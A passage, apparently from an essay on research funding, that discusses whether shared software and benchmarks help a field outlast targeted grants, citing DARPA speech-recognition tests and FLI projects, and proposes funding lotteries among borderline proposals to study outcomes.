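It is also plausible, but unproven, that shared software, data and tests help a topic last after targeted funding ends. DARPA's tests for speech recognition seem to have helped that field stay funded, but other things were changing at the same time. Benjamin Rubinstein's FLI project included plans for software to find weaknesses in learning systems, but AI tools like this can become outdated within a few years.

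A funder could use a lottery to learn which of these choices work. Eight FLI projects ranked too low for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to add money, and it judged from their first-year reports that six had gone fairly well. If borderline proposals are usually that good, a funder could choose among them at random without losing much quality. It could follow the winners and losers for several years after the money ended, ideally recording where they worked as well as what they published.
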